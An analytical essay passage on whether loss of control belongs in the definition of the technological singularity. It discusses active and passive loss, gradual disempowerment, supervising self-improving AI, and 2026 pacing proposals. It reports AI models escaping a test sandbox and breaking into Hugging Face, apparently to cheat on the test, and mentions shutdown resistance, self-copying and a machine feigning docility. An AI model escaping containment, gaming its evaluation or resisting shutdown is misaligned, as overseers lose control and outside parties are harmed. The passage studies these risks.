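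Of the founding texts, Vinge's 1993 paper supports this usage most strongly. According to the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), Vinge defined the singularity as a point that triggers an acceleration too fast for people to predict or control. Just before he introduced the word, Vinge did write of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". That phrase combines both senses of "runaway", and a reader could fairly take it as part of what he meant by "singularity".

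But Vinge also called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and he discussed control separately. Later in the paper he argued that confining a superhuman machine was impractical, an argument he wouldn't have needed if a singularity were uncontrollable by definition. He also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He seems to have confidently expected loss of control to follow from greater minds, whereas Good had at least allowed that people might keep the machine under control. It is unclear whether Wikipedia's editors took their phrase from Vinge, though "runaway" and "uncontrollable" are close in meaning.

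Older definitions rarely mention control. Danaylov collected sixteen, and only two of the writers he quotes describe machines being in control. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would eventually "take control", and the terrorist Ted Kaczynski thought people would drift into depending on machines. Neither passage contains the word "singularity". Two is a slight undercount, because Danaylov's extracts leave out Vinge's "beyond any hope of control" and Good's remark about keeping the machine under control.

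Some careful later definitions also leave out control. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, found that careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires a radical break in history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people. The break must take at most about a decade, and its outcomes must be practically impossible to foresee. Such a break might well be hard to control, but the definition does not require it to be.

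### Control over what?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the work on losing control of AI never defines control. People might control a particular AI system, the pace of a technology, or the direction of society, and they can control any one of these without controlling the others.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control mainly in terms of control over a system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition, which concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that can do all three with every model it runs has control in this sense, whatever its competitors are doing.

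Control over the pace of AI development is different because it depends on many people. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development in case it became necessary. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam. Each company could therefore fully control its own models even if none of them controlled how fast the industry moved.

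Wikipedia's phrase about technological growth seems to refer to the pace of that growth. Taken literally, it may also describe the last two centuries. Governments have banned or delayed particular inventions, but nobody has set the overall speed of technological progress. If growth was already accelerating beyond anyone's control in 1850, uncontrolled acceleration can't distinguish a singularity from ordinary industrial history.

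Control over society's direction is harder to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people losing "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also counts deciding what one wants as part of control. In a hypothetical country where AI advisers grant every request but have shaped what people request over the years, every system would obey and anyone could switch it off. On this broader account, the citizens may still have lost a good deal of control.

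### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February 2026, says that control is lost when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control".

The new wording covers cases that the old one might not. Suppose people no longer control the systems that run hospitals, banks and power grids. They could shut them all down tomorrow, but millions would die. There is a clear path to regaining control, but hardly anyone would take it. Kaczynski feared something close to this when he wrote that people would depend on machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

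The word "anyone's" also excludes cases where someone still controls the AI, even if the people it harms do not. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack in which an AI agent broke into a company and encrypted more than 1,300 records without a human operating it. The victim lost control of its records, but if the criminals who launched the agent could still have stopped it, the agent was under their control and the case would not meet the report's definition. A dictator's obedient army of AI systems would not meet it either, although everyone else in the country might be powerless.

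*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes two ways of losing control. In active loss, AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, in pursuit of their own goals. Researchers look for early signs by testing whether systems can copy themselves without help or will resist being shut down. In passive loss, people cede control, and the systems need not resist. The Singapore Consensus adds that people might deliberately release highly independent systems. This case is hard to classify as either active or passive because someone chooses to give up control all at once.

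Active loss of control requires both the ability to escape control and a tendency to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and noted that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the report, has added to that disagreement.

Passive loss of control requires much less of the machines. Suppose a manager has to approve 500 AI decisions a day and spends ten seconds on each, or about an hour and twenty minutes. She has the authority to refuse any of them but almost no basis for doing so. If she stops reading them, an outsider will see no change, because the same 500 approvals go through every day.

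### An explosion without loss of control

Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, and reactors show that a chain reaction can grow under control. When operators raise a reactor's power, the reaction grows slowly enough for people and control rods to keep up, because a small share of the neutrons arrive seconds late. In a bomb, the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second.

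An intelligence explosion might stay under control if people could examine each new system before it designed the next. Speed makes that harder. If a safety review takes a month and new systems arrive every six months, there is time to finish the review. If they arrive every week, the developer has to either wait for the review, which slows the explosion, or reduce it to a formality. A fast explosion therefore makes loss of control more likely but not certain, which makes loss of control a possible effect of the explosion rather than part of its definition.

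Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability-control gap as the difference between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. Nobody has units for either quantity, so the gap is only a way of organising the question, but it does show that an intelligence explosion and a loss of control can each happen without the other. If, on an imaginary scale, capability rises from 10 to 100 while control rises from 20 to 110, an explosion has occurred but the gap hasn't changed. If capability stays at 10 while control falls from 20 to 5, people have lost their margin of safety without any progress in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

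### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the usual source for the idea that humans could lose control without an intelligence explosion. The Singapore Consensus summarises the scenario as AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Large institutions have served people partly because they needed them, and the mechanism depends on that need shrinking. Companies need workers, and they need customers who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so strikes, tax revolts and mutinies can put pressure on them. A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages is in serious trouble if everyone stops work, but one that gets a twentieth of its revenue that way can mostly ignore them. As AI takes over more of the work, people can still vote and complain, but they lose much of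 the leverage that made them hard to ignore.

Culture could change in the same way. People have always made the songs, stories and arguments that shape other people's lives. If AI systems produce most of these, and provide much of people's companionship, the ideas that spread may be the ones that hold attention best, whether or not they benefit anyone.

These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby for laws that make replacement easier, and a public that gets its news and advice from AI might come to find this normal. People usually rely on one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that will regulate companies, but this works much less well if both are changing in the same way. Competition also makes it hard for companies to avoid replacing people, because a company that keeps its human managers may lose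 to a rival that uses AI instead.

None of these steps requires a system that rebels, redesigns itself, or is more intelligent than a capable person. AI that never improved again could be enough, provided it was cheap and institutions had decades to adopt it.

A weak point in the argument is that somebody may still own the AI. If a few hundred shareholders direct the companies, most people have lost influence, but the shareholders still control the systems. This looks more like oligarchy than loss of control in the sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A defender would have to show that competition leaves the owners little choice either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count the loss as permanent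 only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains, and they think this could happen even while people are alive and prosperous.

Danaylov includes Kaczynski's version of this drift among his definitions of the singularity, although it involves no explosion. It would not count as a singularity under Wikipedia's definition, which requires technological growth to accelerate as well as escape control.

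### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their safeguards deliberately turned down. The models got out of their sealed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Shivam, Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the models had changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

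James Barrat took this as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". He seems to assume that controlling a system means keeping it within the limits people set. By that standard he is right, because OpenAI set a boundary and its models crossed it into the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part. But the same standard also counts brief escapes that are usually reversed, such as a dog slipping its lead for ten minutes. By saying "our", Barrat also treats one company's failure with particular models as humanity's failure with AI in general.

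Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. Jackson accepts that an escape from the test environment and a loss of control would be part of a singularity, but he says AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge similarly described the episode as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The models never abandoned the goal of a high score. The economist Ajay Agrawal went further and argued that AI systems "do not want anything".

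People can lose control of a machine whether or not it set its own goal. A car with a stuck accelerator has no goals, but its driver has lost control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI may seek resources or greater freedom of action simply because they help with the task it was given. Jackson's point is therefore a poor reason to think OpenAI kept control. It is a better reason to deny that the break-in was a singularity, but only under a definition that, unlike Good's argument, requires machines to set their own goals.

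For Marcus, control mainly means being able to stop AI. He writes that a person at OpenAI launched the test ("It wasn't spontaneous combustion; it was a drill") and that a physical firewall or ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. He also argues that people can still shut AI off whenever they want, and that greed is the main reason they don't.

He is right that a test with the safeguards turned down is poor evidence of how well those safeguards work. But OpenAI intended the sealed environment to hold, and it has to explain why the environment failed, even though this happened during a test. The missing firewall shows that OpenAI could have kept control, but it may still have lost control for a while.

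The argument that we can shut AI off is valid within limits. Jackson notes that OpenAI could still shut the models down, and nobody has shown that the models could have prevented this. However, a switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and these models were active for several days. Shutting AI off may also require several companies to act together. Suppose five companies would all prefer that everyone paused, but each would rather continue than pause alone. Each can switch off its own systems, yet the industry carries on, which is the problem Gao described. Marcus attributes this to greed, but it could also happen among companies that were only afraid of one another.

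Marcus draws an important distinction between being unable to stop and not wanting to stop, and passive loss of control falls in between. People who have stopped exercising control may be able to take it back for a while, until they forget how to manage without the machines. Marcus concedes that AI is poorly controlled, and he thinks a future superintelligence could escape control unless safety improves a great deal.

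The break-in was probably a brief loss of control under the EU's definition, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models while they were attacking another company. It was not one under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could still shut the models down without extreme cost. The Week quotes a verdict that the break-in showed a "gross failure of security governance" and no "emerging superintelligence". That seems fair, although bad governance is one way people lose control. We can learn very little from the episode about control over the pace of AI or the direction of society.

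### Should the definition include it?

Loss of control arguably belongs in the definition because it is why many people care about a singularity. A machine that designs better machines would be a curiosity if everyone knew it would always do as they asked. "Singularity" could therefore work like "fatal accident", which includes the consequence in its meaning. People also commonly use "singularity" this way now, and a word's meaning depends on how people use it.

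But a definition doesn't have to include the reason people care about the thing it defines. Most people care about earthquakes because buildings fall down, but seismologists define them by the movement of the ground. If an earthquake had to destroy buildings by definition, engineers couldn't ask how to build a house that would survive one.

Including loss of control in the definition of "singularity" answers by definition a question that should depend on evidence. Nobody knows whether people could control an intelligence explosion, because that depends on the machines, the institutions and the time available. But if "singularity" means an explosion that has escaped control, then a singularity can't be controlled, and even someone who thinks explosions are quite controllable has to agree. The definition also implies that a laboratory that kept control through an explosion would have prevented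 the singularity, even if its machines were just as intelligent as the ones that would have escaped.

Including loss of control in the definition would also make forecasts harder to interpret. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion this century and a 40% chance that people would lose control of it if it happened. Another gives a 20% chance of an explosion and is certain that people would lose control. If the definition includes loss of control, both will put the chance of a singularity at 20%. Yet the first has good reason to fund research on control, while the second should think such research hopeless and try to prevent the explosion. If the definition leaves control out, their forecasts are 50% and 20%, and the disagreement is clear.

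Milder wordings avoid some of these problems. Rosman said only that progress becomes hard to control, and Rigsby wrote that people cannot "easily" control it. Something hard to control may still be under control, so these definitions leave open whether control is lost. They are vague about how hard control has to be, and they still need to specify what people are trying to control.

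## Would a powerful AI under human supervision count?

If loss of control is not part of the definition, a singularity could happen while people remain in charge. Imagine a laboratory with an AI that surpasses every human researcher and designs its own successors, each more capable than the last. The staff might supervise it in one of three ways:

- Informed approval: people choose the AI's aims, understand each new design and approve it before the AI goes ahead.
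- Blind veto: people can refuse any design, but they cannot follow the reasoning behind it.
- Paper veto: people have the right to refuse, but competition with rivals or dependence on the AI makes refusing too costly.

The four views of the singularity give these verdicts:

| View | Informed approval | Blind veto | Paper veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Yes, if the machines rapidly get far beyond us | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
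| Greater minds | Doubtful, because people can still follow the designs | Yes | Yes |
| Growth | Only if output speeds up enough | Only if output speeds up enough | Only if output speeds up enough |
| Gradual | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it may not be gentle |

On the self-improvement view, all three cases meet the main requirement because a machine designs the next machine. Needing approval doesn't change that, just as an architect still designs a building that needs planning permission. Good and Chalmers never required the machine to act without permission, so whether they would count these cases depends on how far and how fast the machines improve. Klainerman requires a process without ongoing human intervention, so he would accept the paper veto at most. Oddly, if the staff study every proposal for two years and then start signing without reading, his singularity arguably begins on the day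 they stop reading, even though the machines carry on as before.

Whether a supervised AI counts as a greater mind depends on whether people could understand designs by a mind greater than theirs. They could up to a point, because following a solution is often easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 works. Vinge, however, had in mind a difference like that between a chimpanzee and a human, and no explanation would help a chimpanzee follow the design of an aircraft. If the staff understand every step, their AI is probably not yet a greater mind in his sense.

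The blind veto fits Vinge's definition much better. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that even if people could keep thinking machines obedient, perhaps by switching them off when necessary, humanity would feel "greatly humbled". Vinge imagined an obedient, willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream, but thought it would still bring "a new universe we never really understood".

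The growth view defines a singularity by how fast the economy grows, so human supervision matters only if it changes that rate. If people can veto the AI's decisions only on paper, because they depend on it too much to refuse it, that doesn't show that the economy has been transformed. A country can depend completely on its power grid and still grow by 2% a year.

Altman expects people to stay in control, so informed approval is close to what he hopes for. Machines that design their successors also go well beyond the self-improvement he calls "larval". A blind veto would also be compatible with his definition. Under a paper veto, the takeoff would still be under way, but he would be wrong to reassure people about control.

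If people lose the power to refuse, that alone does not change any of the four verdicts. It would matter only if the definition included loss of control. A case in which people could refuse only in name might then qualify, but one in which they gave informed approval could not.

### Good's docile machine

Good described an explosion under human control several times. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a much larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before. He expected major advances in medicine every month and thought the machines might push human scientists into the background.

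People would still give the orders in this world, at least to the low-grade robots that did the ordinary work, although the main machines would do the robots' thinking. Good thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles, under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. He also considered that a selfish machine might not want to design a better replacement for itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

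He didn't explain how the United Nations would exercise its control, and some of his details suggest that the machines wouldn't be under it. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he expected the machines to decide for themselves to merge. He also joked that people would take the machines' political advice if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

The arrangement seems closest to a blind veto. In a note to the essay, Good recalled his earlier suggestion that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected machines that learn to make such judgements, and he evidently didn't think this ruled out control.

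Good's famous 1965 paragraph also covers control, because his claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph often leave this condition out.

Good's condition shows that an intelligence explosion is compatible with human control. He predicts the explosion without any such condition, then adds the condition in the next sentence, to his claim that people will not need to invent anything else. If an explosion always meant losing control, no machine could meet the condition, and Good would have had no reason to state it.

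It is less clear how people could make sure that a machine met Good's condition. Barrat takes Good to mean that we won't know how to control the machine, so it will have to tell us. That looks circular, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about how to make it trustworthy. A machine that only seemed docile might give advice that sounded as good as a docile machine's.

In his 1959 report, Good relied more on the machines' aims. He thought the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". On this account, people exercise most of their control before the explosion, when they choose the machines' aim.

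Good's 1965 paper raises a further difficulty in its first sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If he was right, people would need the machine too much to switch it off, so from the start they would be unable to use their veto in practice.

### Can slow people supervise fast machines?

Someone might object that a supervised singularity is impossible because people think too slowly. An AI that waits for their checks can't improve at a runaway pace, and if it doesn't wait, they are no longer really supervising it.

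In Vinge's example of the problem, you are confined to your house with limited access to outside data, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. A one-hour meeting of theirs lasts about 114 years for you. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your time, or a minute or two of theirs, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Your mind in this example is ordinary except for its speed. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity", and he thought a better kind of mind would differ from ours much more profoundly.

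The example assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. A machine with the aims Good hoped for would not use its extra time against its keepers. But if the keepers rely on those aims because they can't keep up with the machine's work, they have accepted half of the objection, namely that they can't adequately supervise it.

Institutions are slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If a law takes two years to pass and laboratories release a new model every six months, the models it was written for will be four generations old when it passes.

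Whether human review prevents runaway self-improvement depends on how long the reviews take. Suppose an AI needs six months to design a successor that is twice as capable, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer. The table compares how many months each doubling takes if nobody reviews the designs, if each review takes one month, and if each review takes twice as long as the last because the designs get harder to understand.

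| Doubling | No review | One-month review | Review time doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 1.4 | 16.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 11.6 | 16.6 | 42.6 |

A 32-fold improvement takes five doublings, so the one-month reviews delay it by only five months. The reviews rule out a finite-time blow-up, because each doubling takes at least a month. But at nearly one doubling a month, capability would still grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and if science sped up even a small fraction as much, the change would be explosive in Good's sense. People can therefore slow self-improvement a great deal without preventing a singularity.

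If the reviews keep getting longer, though, people soon become the bottleneck and the loop slows down. Longer reviews seem the more realistic assumption when people have to understand every step, because the machines are getting further ahead of them. The objection is strong against informed approval over a long series of machines, but much weaker against supervision that doesn't take longer as the machines improve.

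### Supervising aims and limits

People often control things they don't understand. A patient can refuse an operation or change surgeons without following the medical reasoning, and a passenger can tell a taxi driver where to go without knowing how the engine works. Similarly, people could decide what an AI is for and what it must never do, and leave the design work to the AI. They would need to decide again only when their aims changed or the machine reached one of its limits, so they would not have to think as fast as the machine.

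Judging a machine by its results works only if people can recognise a bad result in time to respond. A surgical patient benefits from thousands of earlier operations whose results other doctors have seen, but the first machine of a new kind has no such record. If a flaw in its design shows up only two generations later, people who judge by results will approve both the machine and a successor with the same flaw.

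People could also get help from an AI they trust, which might explain a design or warn them about it. This assistant could work as fast as the machine it was checking, so speed would no longer be the main problem, but people would need a reason to trust it. They might start with an assistant they understand thoroughly, use it to check whether a more capable one can be trusted, and repeat this as the machines improve.

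Errors could build up along such a chain. Suppose each new assistant has a 99% chance of being as trustworthy as the one that vouched for it, independently of the others. The chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 90% after ten steps and about 61% after forty-nine, the number it took to reach AI++ with gains of 10% a generation. A short chain might be safe enough, but an intelligence explosion may need a long one.

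The objection from speed therefore doesn't prove that a supervised singularity is impossible. However, if people supervise only the AI's aims and limits, they have to decide whether to veto designs they don't understand. Anyone who thinks that real supervision requires understanding will say that people stopped supervising when they stopped following the designs.

Vinge also doubted that limits would survive competition. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. For the same reason, he thought laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. If he is right, a blind veto will tend to become one that exists only on paper. But companies and countries may accept limits if their rivals do too, and in 2026 several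 AI companies began to discuss such an agreement.

### If people choose the pace

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This suggests that each has the formal power to slow its own development but little practical ability to use it.

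The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the statement asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't call for a pause. Some signatories have doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

Within days of saying that we were in the singularity, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). He evidently thinks that people might be able to set the speed of a singularity that has already begun.

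In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and governments to seek international agreements. He thought these steps could greatly reduce the risk if they gave safety researchers even an extra year or two. But he wasn't asking for progress to be slow, and said it "will still seem fast".

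In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added speed limits to his proposals for legislation. The limits are meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding". After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

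Like the one-month review, the wait sets a minimum time between generations. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the machines worked. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last, and it doesn't by itself require anyone to understand anything. An AI could build a successor alone, and the successor could sit idle for 90 days and then build its own.

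Other parts of the plan have to ensure that people use the time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes possible checkpoints that would stop a model at a certain level of capability until there was evidence that it had specific safety properties. People would then supervise the AI by setting limits, without having to approve every step.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such checks would be strict enough. He worries that companies could game the risk reports and that tests and audits might have no "teeth". He adds that laboratories have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who can't see enough to object would provide little real supervision.

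Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competition with other laboratories. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows some ability to slow down in practice.

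In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both figures are generous because they assume that all progress stops during the waits, when researchers could carry on with older models.

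Governments may be unwilling to enforce a slower pace. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". Others want a stricter law than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Taken literally, his wording would allow a superhuman AI that people could control. But the article describes his bill as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would apply even with informed approval.

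If people manage to choose the pace, the result could still be a singularity on most of these views. On the greater-minds view, a slower pace changes only when the greater minds arrive. On the gradual view, choosing the pace doesn't rule out a singularity. On the self-improvement view, it is still a singularity if machines design their successors and get far beyond us reasonably quickly. Amodei's law would forbid a fully autonomous version of this process, but Good's argument doesn't require full autonomy.

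On the growth view, by contrast, people could prevent a singularity just by holding growth below the threshold. If they limited world economic growth to 10% a year, it would never reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, though the economy would be about 117 times larger after fifty years.

Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, machines might design ever better machines inside a few laboratories while the economy grew at its usual rate. The self-improvement view could count this as a singularity, but the growth view would not.

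People might also be able to adjust the speed of AI development without being able to stop it. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. If people could choose any speed, including zero, they would be in charge of a singularity even if they couldn't follow the machines' reasoning. But being able to slow down only slightly gives them some influence over when it happens and very little over whether it does.
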